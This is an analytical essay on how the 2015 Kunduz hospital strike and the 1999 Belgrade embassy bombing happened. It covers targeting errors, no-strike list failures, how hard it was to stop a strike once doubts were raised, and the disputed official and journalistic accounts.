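The coordinates were correct, but the gunship's camera pointed at a field some 330 metres away because the aircraft was too far off for its sensors to locate a point on the ground precisely. The pilot had moved to that distant orbit after the crew avoided a ground threat earlier that night.

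The television camera showed an empty field where a building should have been, and the crew did not find out whether the coordinates or the camera was wrong. Its operator searched the surroundings for something that looked more like a target and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. "Unless the grids are off, this is the only large complex in the area," one of the crew remarked. The fire control officer then changed the target location in the aircraft's system to the new compound, "since that's most likely what it is".

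That change moved the aim point away from the requested location, and nobody outside the aircraft knew the new coordinates. The navigator told the JTAC that the grid had led to a field and that the crew could see a large complex 300 metres southwest of it. He asked whether the complex was the objective. About 15 seconds later the JTAC said yes. According to the report's unclassified summary, in that time he had asked the commander, who had asked the Afghans.

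The answer did little to identify the target, because none of the people consulted could see what the crew saw. They could confirm only that the objective was a large compound. If the navigator had read out the coordinates of the complex, the JTAC could have compared them with the ones he had just sent and seen that they differed by hundreds of metres. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan faulted the crew for never passing those coordinates to the ground force.

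### Nine people declared hostile

After eight minutes of watching, the navigator reported nine adult men in the compound. Less than a minute later, the JTAC replied that the Taliban controlled it, "so those 9 PAX [people] are hostile".

The two men were talking about different places. The Afghans had reported that the Taliban controlled the intelligence compound, but the nine people were at the hospital. Even if that report was accurate, it gave no information about anyone at the hospital.

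The declaration also broke the rules. The commander had relied on what the Afghans told him, but the NATO mission's tactical guidance did not allow him to declare a target hostile on that basis. Under the standing orders, only the head of Central Command could declare whole groups hostile. The commander had not asked what the nine men were doing. The crew had seen them walking between buildings and sitting in chairs, and could not make out any weapons, but the navigator reported only how many there were, using a term for them that, in the investigators' view, wrongly suggested a hostile force.

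### The second look

The gunship then moved to an orbit directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. The camera operator entered the original coordinates again. This time the camera pointed straight at the intelligence compound, a large hardened building that he compared to "a county prison with cells".

The crew now had the information it needed to correct the mistake. The operator said that the coordinates led to this building, not the one they had been watching, and that he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator answered, "Copy." The pilot, who was monitoring the same intercom channel, did not respond.

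The JTAC told the crew that he had "great confidence in the grids passed", and his confidence was justified. But the navigator replied that those grids had sent the crew to an open field, with the nearest large compound 300 metres away. That had been true from the distant orbit, but from overhead the same coordinates led to a compound, and the navigator never told the JTAC this. If he had, the JTAC's confidence in the grids would probably have led the crew to identify the intelligence compound as the target.

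The navigator asked for a better description. The JTAC, quoting the commander, described an outer wall with several buildings inside and an arch-shaped gate. The investigators remark that this description fits a typical Afghan urban area. Only the gate could distinguish the two compounds, so the crew asked which side it was on. The JTAC said it was on the north side. The hospital had a vehicle gate with a covered overhang on its north side, while the intelligence compound's only vehicle gate was on its south side. The crew discussed whether an overhang could count as an arch and decided it could. In a written statement, one of them said they then knew "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the objective.

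By then the description had passed from an Afghan source through an interpreter to the commander, then to the JTAC and then to the navigator. The real compound had no such gate on the north side, so someone in that chain was wrong. After several interviews, the investigators could not establish exactly who had supplied the information.

The crew had two conflicting pieces of evidence, the requested coordinates and a relayed description of a gate, and acted on the description, which was the weaker one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that requested coordinates point to the right compound 95 times in 100, and that a relayed description puts a gate on the right side 80 times in 100. If both compounds seem equally likely at first, the coordinates favour the intelligence compound by 19 to 1, and the gate favours the hospital by 4 to 1. Together they give odds of 19 to 4, or nearly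 5 to 1, for the intelligence compound. The chance that it is the wrong place is still about one in six, which is far too high to justify firing on either compound. On these numbers, the crew should have told the JTAC that there were two candidates and given him the coordinates of both.

Afterwards the crew also mixed up the names of the buildings. The camera operator had used "prison" for the intelligence compound, which was the right building and fit the description well. But the crew was soon calling the hospital "the prison complex", and then an enemy command post.

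### From "soften the target" to the first round

About a minute after declaring the nine people hostile, and before the second look, the JTAC had told the crew that the commander wanted to lighten the load for the Afghan force. Twenty-two minutes later, he reported that the Afghans planned to clear another compound too, and that the gunship would again be "softening the target" for them. The fire control officer asked his colleagues whether that meant they should shoot, and the navigator said he wasn't sure. When the crew asked the JTAC, he answered that the commander meant to "destroy targets of all opportunity that may impede partner forces' success". The crew members then compared their ideas of what a target of opportunity was.

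The camera operator complained that the JTAC was "being very vague" and said he would stay neutral about whom the order covered. The fire control officer asked if anyone in the compound was carrying anything, and the operator couldn't tell. The crew did not pass these observations on, so the commander never learned that the only people who could see the target had found no sign of a threat.

Meanwhile the Afghan convoy of 14 vehicles was on its way. The commander believed it had come under fire close to the intelligence compound, based on vehicle positions on a tracking display, the sound of automatic gunfire and an Afghan request to "strike now". The convoy was about nine kilometres away, at the north end of the airfield, and nobody was shooting at it. The gunship's infrared operator had been watching it and could have told him. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan called the commander's account inconsistent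 and implausible.

At about 2:02 a.m. the JTAC passed on the request to fire. The navigator asked which rules of engagement applied, and the JTAC cited self-defence. Just before the crew fired, the navigator asked the JTAC to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building in the centre of the compound. The JTAC confirmed it and cleared the crew to engage.

According to the unclassified summary, the ground team was again relying on an Afghan description when it confirmed the T shape. In the recorded exchange, however, the crew mentioned the shape first, after seeing it on camera, and the JTAC only had to agree. The investigators criticised the navigator for this kind of leading communication. If he had given no hint and asked the JTAC to describe the main building, a wrong or hesitant answer might have shown that they meant different places.

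The first round hit at 2:08 a.m., after the crew had watched for 68 minutes. The crew fired all 211 rounds in 30 minutes and 8 seconds.

### Which location to check

Even if someone had properly checked the correct no-strike list that night, the hospital's protection would have depended on which coordinates they used.

The natural coordinates to check were the ones in the request. Everybody had them, and they were right. But they belonged to the intelligence compound, so a search for a protected site at that point would have found nothing. The list, the coordinates and the comparison would all have been correct, and the gunship would still have fired on a hospital 440 metres away. In Belgrade, by contrast, the planners' check found no protected site because the embassy's entry was out of date.

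A wider search would have helped only a little. A circle of 500 metres around the intelligence compound includes the hospital, but a planner would have read the result as a warning about stray rounds. The gunship's cannon can hit one building without touching another several hundred metres away, so the planner would probably have cleared the strike.

A map with protected sites marked would have been more useful than a yes-or-no search. The investigators thought the commander and the JTAC would have been less likely to confuse the two compounds if they had known the hospital's location and appearance. The navigator had described a large complex 300 metres southwest of the grid. On such a map, the hospital lies southwest of the intelligence compound, so a JTAC looking at it would have had good reason to ask whether the crew was describing the hospital.

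Checking the aim point against the no-strike list would have needed no such insight. The fire control system and the list both had the hospital's position, so any comparison would have produced a match. But from 1:00 until 2:07 a.m., only the crew knew what they were aiming at. To make the comparison, either the crew needed the list or someone with the list needed the aim point.

The crew could also have compared the aim point with the requested location, which requires no list. They knew the two were hundreds of metres apart because the navigator had asked for the distance and been told it, but no rule required anyone to explain such a gap before firing. This comparison would have caught the error without anyone knowing the building was a hospital, and it would have protected an unlisted house just as well. If the Afghans had supplied the hospital's coordinates by mistake, however, the two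 locations would have matched, and only checking the list could have revealed the error.

Other ways of recognising the hospital were unreliable at night. Two MSF flags lay on the roof, but the building had no red cross, red crescent or large "H". The investigators thought such a marking might have prevented the strike. The hospital was also well lit, even though people in the city knew that military aircraft were overhead. The investigators thought this should have raised questions, because the crew also saw people behaving normally and carrying no visible weapons. But a gunner has to interpret lights and flags through a sensor, and no-strike lists are kept because people often get this wrong.

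### The match nobody made

At 2:07 a.m., less than a minute before the first round, the gunship's electronic warfare officer radioed the target's coordinates to the air headquarters' operations centre, where staff had the no-strike list. The same headquarters had e-mailed the hospital's location to the crew the evening before, but the e-mail never arrived.

Nobody there acknowledged the call. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, the staff did not write down the coordinates, read them back or plot them on a map. The warfare officer had used the wrong radio procedure, and the recording is garbled, so it isn't certain how much the listeners understood. The crew did not wait for a reply and had no instruction to do so.

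Nobody at the headquarters compared the coordinates with the no-strike list. The match would not have been obvious to a listener, because MSF had sent the hospital's location as latitude and longitude, while the crew read out a military grid reference, a string of letters and digits. Somebody had to convert one into the other or plot both on a map. Officers at another headquarters did so later, while the attack was under way, and the coordinates fell on the hospital, so the data were good enough for the check to work.

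It is less clear whether this could have worked in under a minute. An officer would have had to take down the grid reference, plot it, notice the hospital and get an order to hold fire back to the aircraft. That might just have been possible with a computer that displayed the list automatically. It probably wasn't possible by hand, though even a late match would have shortened the half hour of firing. The crew could have sent the same coordinates an hour earlier, when the fire control officer first changed the target location, which would have given the staff ample time even with a paper map.

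The call announced the strike but did not work as a check, because the crew did not wait for an answer. An annex to the investigation report recommended a standing procedure for the different headquarters to hear the clearance to fire, when time allows, before a gunship used its weapons. This would help only if someone plotted the coordinates each time. After dozens of strikes with no protected site nearby, an officer could easily start acknowledging the call without looking at the map.

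### The list failure among the other causes

In their summary, the investigators blamed "leadership failures at many levels". They did not regard the missing list as the main cause, and their findings give more space to the rules of engagement than to the list.

Their case is strong on the rules. Only the general in charge of the NATO mission could approve fire in preparation for an assault, so the commander had no authority to order it. The self-defence rules he cited required a hostile act or, depending on the authority, hostile intent, and the crew saw neither in the 68 minutes they watched. The investigators concluded that it was unreasonable to regard either compound as a lawful target, including the one the commander intended to hit.

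This makes the rules a more basic safeguard than the list in one respect. If the commander and the pilot had followed them, the gunship would not have fired on any building, whatever was on the list. If the crew had had the list and nothing else had changed, it would presumably have recognised the hospital and fired on the intelligence compound instead. It would still have been firing without authority at a building whose occupants nobody had identified.

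CENTCOM also named fatigue as a contributing factor, which fits the soldiers on the ground better than the aircrew. By the evening of 1 October the soldiers had gone more than 60 hours without sleep, and the fighting continued the next day. Exhaustion may help explain why the commander misread a tracking display and believed that distant gunfire was aimed at the convoy. For the aircrew, the investigators pointed to inexperience. The crew had flown only one previous combat mission together, and several members had struggled in training. The JTAC was on his first deployment in that role. The air headquarters had nevertheless rated the mission's risk as low. The investigators reviewed 41 such ratings from September and early October, and none was high.

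The command failures began earlier. The headquarters in charge of the US ground force believed that the Afghans were heading for the intelligence agency's prison, in the south of the city, when they were heading for its compound. It had a Predator drone watching the prison, and the drone turned to the hospital only towards the end of the strike. The investigators also noted that the procedures for coordinating troops and aircraft worked acceptably but that none of them focused on non-combatants. Nobody at the scene had a way of keeping track of hospitals like the one everyone had for friendly soldiers.

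General Campbell, who had ordered the investigation, rejected some of its general findings as unrelated to the proximate cause of the strike. He kept the finding that a single data link was the gunship's only potential source of information such as the no-strike list. He evidently considered the failure to deliver the list an important cause of the strike.

The crew should have had the no-strike list, although having it might not have been enough. The crew already had the correct grid reference and persuaded itself that it was wrong. A hospital symbol on the aim point would have been harder to dismiss than a gap of 300 metres, and it would have given the camera operator, who was already uneasy, definite evidence to cite. But the symbol had to be on the display that the crew was using to aim. If the crew had carried the list in a folder and looked up the requested coordinates when they first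 came over the radio, it would have found no entry for them, and might have gone on to watch the hospital with more confidence than before.

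## Stopping a strike when someone doubts the target

Once a wrong target has passed the formal checks, only a person who notices the mistake can still stop the strike. An intelligence officer questioned the Belgrade target three days before the bombing, but the bomber flew its mission anyway. In Kunduz, the gunship kept firing for almost 19 minutes after people at the hospital first called to report the attack.

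### A doubt about one building in Belgrade

The officer had no part in planning the strike. According to the CIA statement, he came across the nomination by chance, and it was unrelated to his usual work. But he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that correctly placed the directorate's headquarters a block away from the nominated building.

On Tuesday 4 May he phoned the officer responsible for the target at the US task force in Naples. He said he believed the headquarters was a block away and that he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his belief, but he did not pass it on before leaving for training on 6 and 7 May. The CIA attributes this to "a variety of circumstances", although he seems to have had all of Wednesday to call. He also saw no reason to hurry, because he did not yet know that the headquarters was on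 the target list.

When he returned to his office on Friday afternoon, he learned that the bombing was planned for that night. If he worked in Washington, it was already evening in Belgrade. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday, but another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters.

The people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. The CIA concedes that recollections of the call differ.

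The caller said the building might not be the headquarters without saying what it was, so his listeners could still rely on a folder that connected it with the directorate. But the only known basis for that connection was the estimate from house numbers, which he was disputing. If the headquarters was somewhere else, nobody had any evidence that the directorate used this building at all.

Neither side suspected that the building was an embassy, but the caller didn't need to suspect that for the error to be found. On 4 May, three days before the strike, anyone in Naples could still have asked how the CIA knew that this was the headquarters, and the answer would have led back to a pencil mark on a map.

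No senior manager who could have intervened heard about the problem. The officer had contacted, or tried to contact, working-level officials who had helped prepare the nomination. They were a sensible first contact because they could have told him how the building had been found. But apparently none of them had to report his question to anyone with the power to take the target off the list. Nobody added the question to the target folder either, where the next reviewer would have seen it. It depended on two people, and when it mattered one was away at training and the other could not be reached.

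### Nineteen minutes in Kunduz

The hospital's first call got through to the right organisation. Within minutes, the special operations headquarters at Bagram airfield, which was in charge of the US ground force, knew that someone was attacking the hospital from the air. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan reconstructed what followed:

| Time | Message | What the recipient could see |
|---|---|---|
| 2:19 a.m. | MSF's country representative calls an officer of the Bagram headquarters on his mobile phone | The hospital on a map display, but no pictures from the gunship |
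| About 2:30 | The headquarters questions the gunship's crew by radio | The building under fire, but no list of protected sites |
| 2:33 | The officer, who has called MSF back, tells the operations centre: "You're hitting the Trauma Center" | The hospital's coordinates, which match the map display |
| By 2:38 | The headquarters calls the American commander in the police compound | Neither the hospital nor the gunship's pictures |
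| 2:38 | The JTAC, on the commander's order, tells the crew to stop | The building under fire |
| 3:03 | A UN official calls NATO's headquarters | Nothing that could help, because the firing is over |

The time of the radio call is estimated from the investigators' finding that the firing continued for eight minutes afterwards. Other MSF staff and the UN's humanitarian office also alerted military commands during the attack.

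Part of the delay came from working out who was shooting, which CENTCOM says was unclear at first because of the fighting around the city. The staff at Bagram were also supporting an operation elsewhere and a resupply flight to the police compound, and were still mistaken about where the Afghan force was heading.

The radio conversation with the gunship nearly exposed the error. The headquarters asked the crew for the target's coordinates and received them. Two minutes later, it asked whether the gunship's fire was affecting a large compound to the south, which it then identified as "the Kunduz Trauma Center". It wanted to confirm that the rounds were hitting only armed people north of the hospital. "That's a negative," the crew replied, explaining that all the fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building or in its compound.

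The crew heard the hospital's name while firing on the hospital. But the question was about a hospital south of the target, so the crew had no reason to connect the name with the building on its screens. The answer was also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the hospital was untouched or that the rounds were hitting a building and not just people in the open. Headquarters already had the coordinates and could have settled the matter by comparing them with the hospital's position on the map.

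The headquarters then asked a better question, which was whether someone had reported this position or it was "actively engaging friendly forces". The crew said that the JTAC had described it as under Taliban control and that the Afghan convoy was driving towards it. They also reported possibly 40 to 50 people there, compared with nine before the firing began. Nothing in this answer suggested that anyone in the building was attacking. The headquarters acknowledged the information and let the firing continue.

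Meanwhile, the officer who had taken MSF's call was calling back to confirm the hospital's location, which his headquarters already had.

The investigators give two times for when the headquarters realised what was happening, 2:25 and 2:33, so the order to stop took either 13 minutes or five. Either delay is hard to defend, because the headquarters had just been talking to the crew. It never told the gunship to "cease fire", or even to "check fire", the standard order for a temporary halt. Instead it called the ground commander, asked him to get in touch over another system, and told him about the hospital. He told the JTAC, who told the crew, "we can cease fire mission on objective."

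That was a weak way to stop an attack on a hospital, and it didn't quite work. One round was still in a gun that had malfunctioned. The JTAC first authorised the crew to fire it into the same target, then called "cease fire", and the crew fired it into an open field.

The order may not have saved anyone. According to the investigators' narrative, the last round hit the hospital at 2:37, a minute before the order, although the attack length they give implies 2:38. CENTCOM credits the commander with halting the strike, but the investigators wrote in their summary that by the time the headquarters understood, "it was too late". MSF maintains that the attack lasted more than an hour, according to Texas Public Radio's *Pentagon Report Says Airstrike On Afghan Hospital Wasn't A War Crime*.

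The crew fired about seven rounds a minute on average. At that rate, an order to stop at 2:21, two minutes after MSF's first call, would have spared the hospital more than 100 of the 211 rounds. The number of rounds doesn't show how many lives that would have saved.

The crew was unlikely to stop on its own. Reporters asked General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command when it released the investigation, why the gunship kept firing when nobody was shooting from the building. He said, according to Texas Public Radio, that crews often can't see hostile fire through their sensors and that the enemy had adapted to being watched. Someone the investigators interviewed, whose name the military blacked out, said that in his experience insurgents tried to act normally when a gunship was overhead, and civilians did not. By that reasoning, people sitting quietly outside a hospital looked like insurgents,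 and it is hard to see how they could have shown that they were civilians.

### What a working halt needs

Both warnings reached someone, but not anyone who could stop the strike and knew that this was his job. The officer in the Belgrade case had to work out whom to call. MSF was better prepared because it had already discussed a possible evacuation with the Bagram headquarters, but its contact still had to carry the news to the operations centre, leave to make another call and come back. A reliable way to stop a strike requires a post staffed at all hours, with a number that outsiders and junior officers know and the authority to order a pause directly. Bagram had a radio link for such an order. The investigators faulted the operations centre for not using it to order a ceasefire, so they evidently thought the centre could have done so.

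The caller and the people being warned also need to be talking about the same place. In Belgrade the target was misnamed, so "the headquarters" could mean either of two buildings. If the caller had said that the building at the coordinates in the folder was unidentified, his listeners would have found it harder to treat it as another of the directorate's offices. Using a target number would also have worked. In Kunduz, MSF knew the hospital by name, while the crew knew it by shape and coordinates. Callers under fire can't be expected to supply a military grid reference, so the operations centre has to look up the position of the named place and compare it with the aim point.

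The hardest part is deciding what happens to a strike while the doubt is unresolved. In both cases the strike went ahead while people looked into it. A rule that put doubted strikes on hold by default would have kept the Belgrade target off the list from 4 May until a named officer had recorded how the discrepancy was resolved, even though the man who raised it was away. In Kunduz, the same principle would have meant a temporary halt for every aircraft firing in the city. The headquarters could have given that order at 2:19, before it knew which aircraft was responsible, and investigated while none of them was firing.

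Such a rule also has to define what counts as an answer. On the gunship, "Copy" had passed for an answer to the camera operator's doubts. After the strike, an officer at the air headquarters reviewed the gunship's recording with a military lawyer and believed that the crew had followed the correct procedure for confirming the target. An email from that morning mentions about ten minutes of dialogue on the subject, but in that dialogue people were confirming one another's mistake. Resolving a doubt requires evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed identification, such as a comparison of the aim point with the requested location.

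In his substituted recommendations, General Campbell called for backup communications when systems fail and a procedure explaining how to use the no-strike list. None of his five general recommendations covered what an operations centre should do when a hospital calls to say it is under attack.

### False alarms and troops under fire

There are two serious objections to making strikes easy to stop. An enemy could learn to phone in false reports of hospitals, and soldiers who depend on air support could die during a pause. Both dangers are realistic. Between 29 September and the evening of 2 October, US forces directed 22 air strikes around Kunduz, 13 of them by troops on the ground acting in self-defence. If any phone call could have interrupted those strikes, the police compound might have fallen.

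The objections are about costs, so it helps to write the costs down. Let p be the probability that the caller is right, H the harm of continuing to fire if so, and D the harm of a needless pause if the caller is wrong. A pause does less expected harm than continuing when

p > D / (D + H)

One rule for all strikes would be a mistake, because a pause can do much more harm in some strikes than in others. With invented numbers for illustration, if hitting a hospital for another five minutes is 20 times as bad as a needless five-minute pause, a pause is worth it once the chance that the caller is right exceeds about 5 per cent. If soldiers are about to be overrun and a needless pause would be as bad as hitting the hospital, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

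False calls lower p, since a commander who has received ten of them will rightly doubt the eleventh. The remedy is to check each claim quickly. To pass the check, a fraudulent caller would have to name a site that was on the no-strike list and that an aircraft was firing on. MSF's call met both conditions, and it came from an organisation headquarters already knew. Once the coordinates matched, there was hardly any doubt left. A call that failed the check could still prompt a closer look without delaying the strike for long.

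Pausing the Belgrade strike would have done almost no harm, because the directorate's office building would still have been there the following night. The officer's memory of an old report was weak evidence, but it was more than enough to justify a few days' delay. By Friday, with the bomber on its way, a halt would have wasted a mission, which is still a small loss if the building has not been identified.

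Kunduz is a harder case because the commander said he was acting in self-defence, so a rule with an exception for troops under fire would have let him continue. But nobody was attacking the convoy he thought he was protecting, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan concluded that the target was not time-sensitive. The exception is necessary, but a commander who can't see the troops should be able to invoke it only if someone who can see them, such as the gunship's infrared operator, confirms that they are under attack.

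## Working out what failed: the disputed accounts of both strikes

The US government carried out both strikes, investigated them and decided what to publish about them. China and two European newspapers claimed that the Belgrade strike was deliberate. If so, the no-strike list may never have failed. MSF mostly disputes how long the Kunduz attack lasted, who should be held accountable for it and who should investigate it.

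### China's objections

When Pickering went to Beijing in June 1999 to explain the bombing, Chinese officials rejected nearly every step of his account, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000). They argued that the US must have known the embassy's address and the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade, and that it was illogical to find a bombing target with a method meant for soldiers in the field. They found it inconceivable that every review had missed the error. They also argued that the US updated its target databases frequently and kept targets clearly apart from the no-hit list, so nobody could have entered the embassy as the directorate by mistake.

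These arguments are mostly about what a competent government would have done. The point about the address is true of the US government as a whole, since Pickering admitted that some of its employees knew where the embassy was. But forces keep no-strike lists because the people who know a building are usually not the people who approve targets. The ministry offered no evidence that the US updated its databases frequently, and a month later Hamre and Tenet told Congress that it did not, which embarrassed their own agencies.

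In April 2000, China added that the embassy was "clearly marked on the US maps" and looked nothing like the directorate, half a kilometre away. One such map from before the strike would have been strong evidence, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) does not name any. The State Department made clear that it would give no further explanation, according to the Associated Press' *China Still Unappeased on Embassy Bombing* (2000).

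American officials could see why the Chinese were suspicious. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999) reports that officials said the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence-gathering centre and that two of the three dead were intelligence officers, not journalists. This is weaker evidence of deliberate targeting than it seems, because five 2,000-pound bombs on one embassy had a good chance of destroying whatever was most valuable inside, whether or not anyone had aimed at it.

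### The claim that the strike was deliberate

The Observer in London and Politiken in Copenhagen made the most detailed case against the official account. *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately* (Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy, 1999) reported that the embassy was removed from a list of prohibited targets because NATO had detected it relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. An intelligence officer who had monitored Yugoslav radio from Macedonia said the signals stopped when NATO bombed President Milosevic's residence on 23 April and resumed a day later, this time from the embassy compound. A NATO flight controller in Naples described a "don't hit" map of churches, hospitals and embassies that showed the Chinese embassy at its current address.

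None of these officers gave his name. FAIR says the reporters relied on about six serving or retired officers and intelligence officials from NATO states, including a four-star general, and that the European sources said they would lose their jobs if identified. That is a reasonable ground for anonymity, but without names, readers cannot judge what each source was in a position to know.

The article says three officers, in Naples, Macedonia and Brussels, confirmed the story "in detail", but the only thing it reports all three knowing is that the embassy was relaying signals. It cites unspecified senior sources in Europe and the US for the claim that the embassy was removed from the prohibited list. A radio monitor in Macedonia could know where a signal came from and know nothing about a CIA target folder in Washington.

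The map is also hard to reconcile with the claim that somebody took the embassy off the prohibited list in April, because an up-to-date map of places to avoid should no longer have shown it. The map may have been older (the reporters gave no date for it), or NATO and the Americans may have kept separate lists.

The dates are a bigger problem for the claim that the strike was deliberate. According to the CIA statement, the officer with the three maps tried to locate the directorate in mid-April. By the Observer's own account, the embassy began relaying signals only after 23 April. If both dates are right, the CIA had marked the embassy building as its target about a week before anyone had the alleged reason to bomb it. In that case, the strike could have been deliberate only if someone later noticed the coincidence and let the bombing go ahead. But the mid-April date comes from the CIA, so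 it will not convince anyone who thinks the agency invented the whole story.

In November the Observer added a motive, reporting that the Serbian paramilitary leader Arkan was using the embassy (quoted in War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade*). This and the earlier claim could both be true, but the new article still named no one who had given or seen an order.

Governments offered little more than denials. Britain rejected the October report within days, according to The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*. When Lord Judd asked in Parliament whether the government accepted the Observer's analysis, a minister replied, without mentioning the map, that the bombing was "a tragic accident" which NATO had considered in detail at the time (Hansard (1999)).

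### The case for a mistake

Steven Lee Myers, the New York Times's Pentagon correspondent, published the main rival investigation on 17 April 2000. He drew on leaked documents and some thirty interviews, found no evidence that anyone had meant to hit the embassy, and described a wider set of errors than officials had admitted, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *NATO bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024). Most of his sources were unnamed too, and FAIR complained that he had identified none of these as European, although the accusation that the strike was deliberate came mostly from European officers.

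One officer, General Jean-Pierre Kelche, France's chief of defence staff, did speak to Myers on the record. He said he had not objected to the target because he had been told it was an arms storage facility. He had no obvious reason to protect the CIA, so his statement is good evidence that the target's false description had reached an allied government, though it doesn't show what people in Washington knew.

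FAIR also pointed out that the CIA division behind the nomination was part of the agency's covert-operations side, and that CIA counter-proliferation analysts had named China in 1997 as the leading supplier of goods for weapons of mass destruction. These facts suggest a motive for a small group within the CIA, which could have acted without a NATO decision. But the division had no experience of targeting or of the Balkans, so it was also likely to make an honest mistake.

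Salon (2000) reported that William Arkin, a former Army intelligence officer who had studied the bombing sites, concluded that the Observer was wrong. His opinion carries some weight because he was a consultant to Human Rights Watch and a strong critic of the air campaign. FAIR objected that he had interviewed only US air staff for an earlier article that reached the same conclusion.

The two newspaper investigations disagree about whether NATO ever bombed the real directorate. The Observer reported that it did so later, while the Times, according to FAIR's summary, reported that it never did. Reported distances between the embassy and the directorate range from 300 metres (Pickering) to 1,000 yards (a CIA officer, according to the Times). Surveyors could have measured the distance at any time, so these disagreements suggest that facts were not checked carefully.

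A mistake is still the more likely explanation. The dates favour it, and Myers told Columbia Journalism Review in 2024 that no other journalist had been able to match the Observer's main assertions. Holsoe, who wrote for Politiken, and Sweeney, who wrote for the Observer, told the BBC in 2019 that they stood by their work. Myers's own article ended with Porter Goss, a Republican congressman briefed by the Pentagon and the CIA, who said he was confident the strike was not deliberate "unless some people are lying to me" (quoted by Ackerman, 2000, in *Mission*).

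Myers's findings change one part of the official story. The CIA said the officer who doubted the target first phoned Naples three days before the strike. According to FAIR's summary, a CIA analyst, apparently the same man, had already called an official at NIMA, the mapping agency, eight days before the strike. The official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between the analyst and the officer who had proposed the target, then sent the analyst six more images, which convinced him that the building was not the directorate. The doubt had therefore reached one of the agencies whose databases had the embassy in the wrong place, and a rule that put doubted targets on hold would have had even more time to work than the official account suggests.

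### What each version would mean for the list

If the official account is right, the list failed because the embassy's record was out of date. But if the Observer's main claim is right, the list worked until someone with authority removed the embassy. In that case, better records would not have helped, and the useful safeguard would have been a rule about who may remove an entry, with a permanent note of who removed it and why.

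A less discussed possibility is that the flight controller's map was real and correct, but nobody meant to hit the embassy. Pickering said only that none of the databases "used to verify target information" had the right address, which does not rule out a correct map in Naples. The US task force that took the doubting officer's calls was in the same city. If the map did exist, the failure would look more like Kunduz, where a headquarters had the right information but it never reached the people who needed it.

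In all of these versions, a reviewer searching the list would have found no embassy near the target. The reviewers could therefore have testified honestly that nothing came up, whether the record was out of date or someone had removed it. The US official who first suspected that the strike on the defence ministry had hit the embassy said the database still gave the embassy's old address on the night of the bombing. That favours the out-of-date record, although he, too, was speaking for the Pentagon.

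### The tribunal's review

In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to investigate NATO's bombing campaign. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the committee accepted that nobody involved had realised the target was the Chinese embassy, and recommended against an investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that officials of another agency had given senior leaders wrong information. It did not discuss whether those officials might be responsible. Amnesty International reported that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she accepted the advice.

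The committee was in no position to judge the facts independently. It worked only from documents, mostly public ones, and spoke to nobody who had run or flown the campaign. It tended to assume that NATO governments had explained their actions honestly. When the prosecutor's office sent NATO specific questions in February 2000, NATO took three months to reply and did not address the individual incidents.

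The committee quoted Pickering at length on the embassy strike and repeated Tenet's description of the databases as the "critical linchpin". It never mentioned the Observer's allegation in its six paragraphs on the strike. Anyone who counts its report as a further source for the official account is relying on a circular check, as the European Command did. The committee did add a legal judgement that the evidence before it did not justify a criminal investigation, which is a much narrower conclusion than finding that the strike was an accident.

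One detail in the committee's report does count against the Observer. The newspaper's reporters had written that the embassy emptied every night, but the committee noted reports of fifty people in the embassy buildings at the time of the attack.

### What MSF disputes about Kunduz

The objections from Doctors Without Borders (MSF) do not contradict most of the official account. In questions published the day the report came out, MSF referred to a "targeting error" and asked why nobody had caught or stopped it. Nobody disputes which building the gunship hit, or that MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates beforehand.

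In November 2015, Campbell approved the investigators' count of 30 dead in the Kunduz strike. MSF later raised its own figure to 42. CENTCOM acknowledged the increase and said it had relied mainly on MSF for casualty figures and had not verified them independently. So the investigators' figure is an earlier stage of the same count, and 42 is the better number.

The investigators and MSF disagree about how long the attack lasted. The investigators put it at about 30 minutes and MSF at more than an hour, and MSF asked the military to reconcile the two. An aircraft's recordings are normally better evidence of when its guns fired than the memories of people under fire, but the military holds those recordings and redacted many of the times in the report it published. If MSF is right, the firing went on well past 3 a.m., and the failure to stop it after the first phone call at 2:19 was far worse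 than the investigators admitted. Under either account, the hospital's entry on the no-strike list was correct but of no use to the crew.

MSF also asked how the Afghan forces had described the target. After the strike, Afghan authorities claimed that the Taliban had been using the hospital to launch attacks. MSF strongly denied this, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* found a lack of evidence for it. The investigators found that no gunfire had come from the hospital. Still, the claim raises the possibility that someone on the Afghan side wanted the hospital hit and deliberately described it as the target. But the Afghans supplied the correct coordinates for the intelligence compound, and someone who wanted the gunship to attack the hospital would more likely have sent the hospital's coordinates. Even if the description was malicious,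 comparing the aim point with the no-strike list would have shown that the target was the hospital.

It is also unclear how much American forces knew about the hospital from surveillance, beyond what the gunship's crew had seen on an earlier mission. Evidence of closer surveillance would be more damaging, since analysts who study a building for days ought to look it up. It would mean more people could have recognised the hospital, but the screen the crew used to aim did not show what those people knew.

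### Why MSF wanted an outside inquiry

MSF asked for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The military inquiry was serious. CENTCOM says three generals from outside Afghanistan led it, interviewed more than 65 witnesses, visited the hospital and had full access to classified information. The generals also harshly criticised their colleagues.

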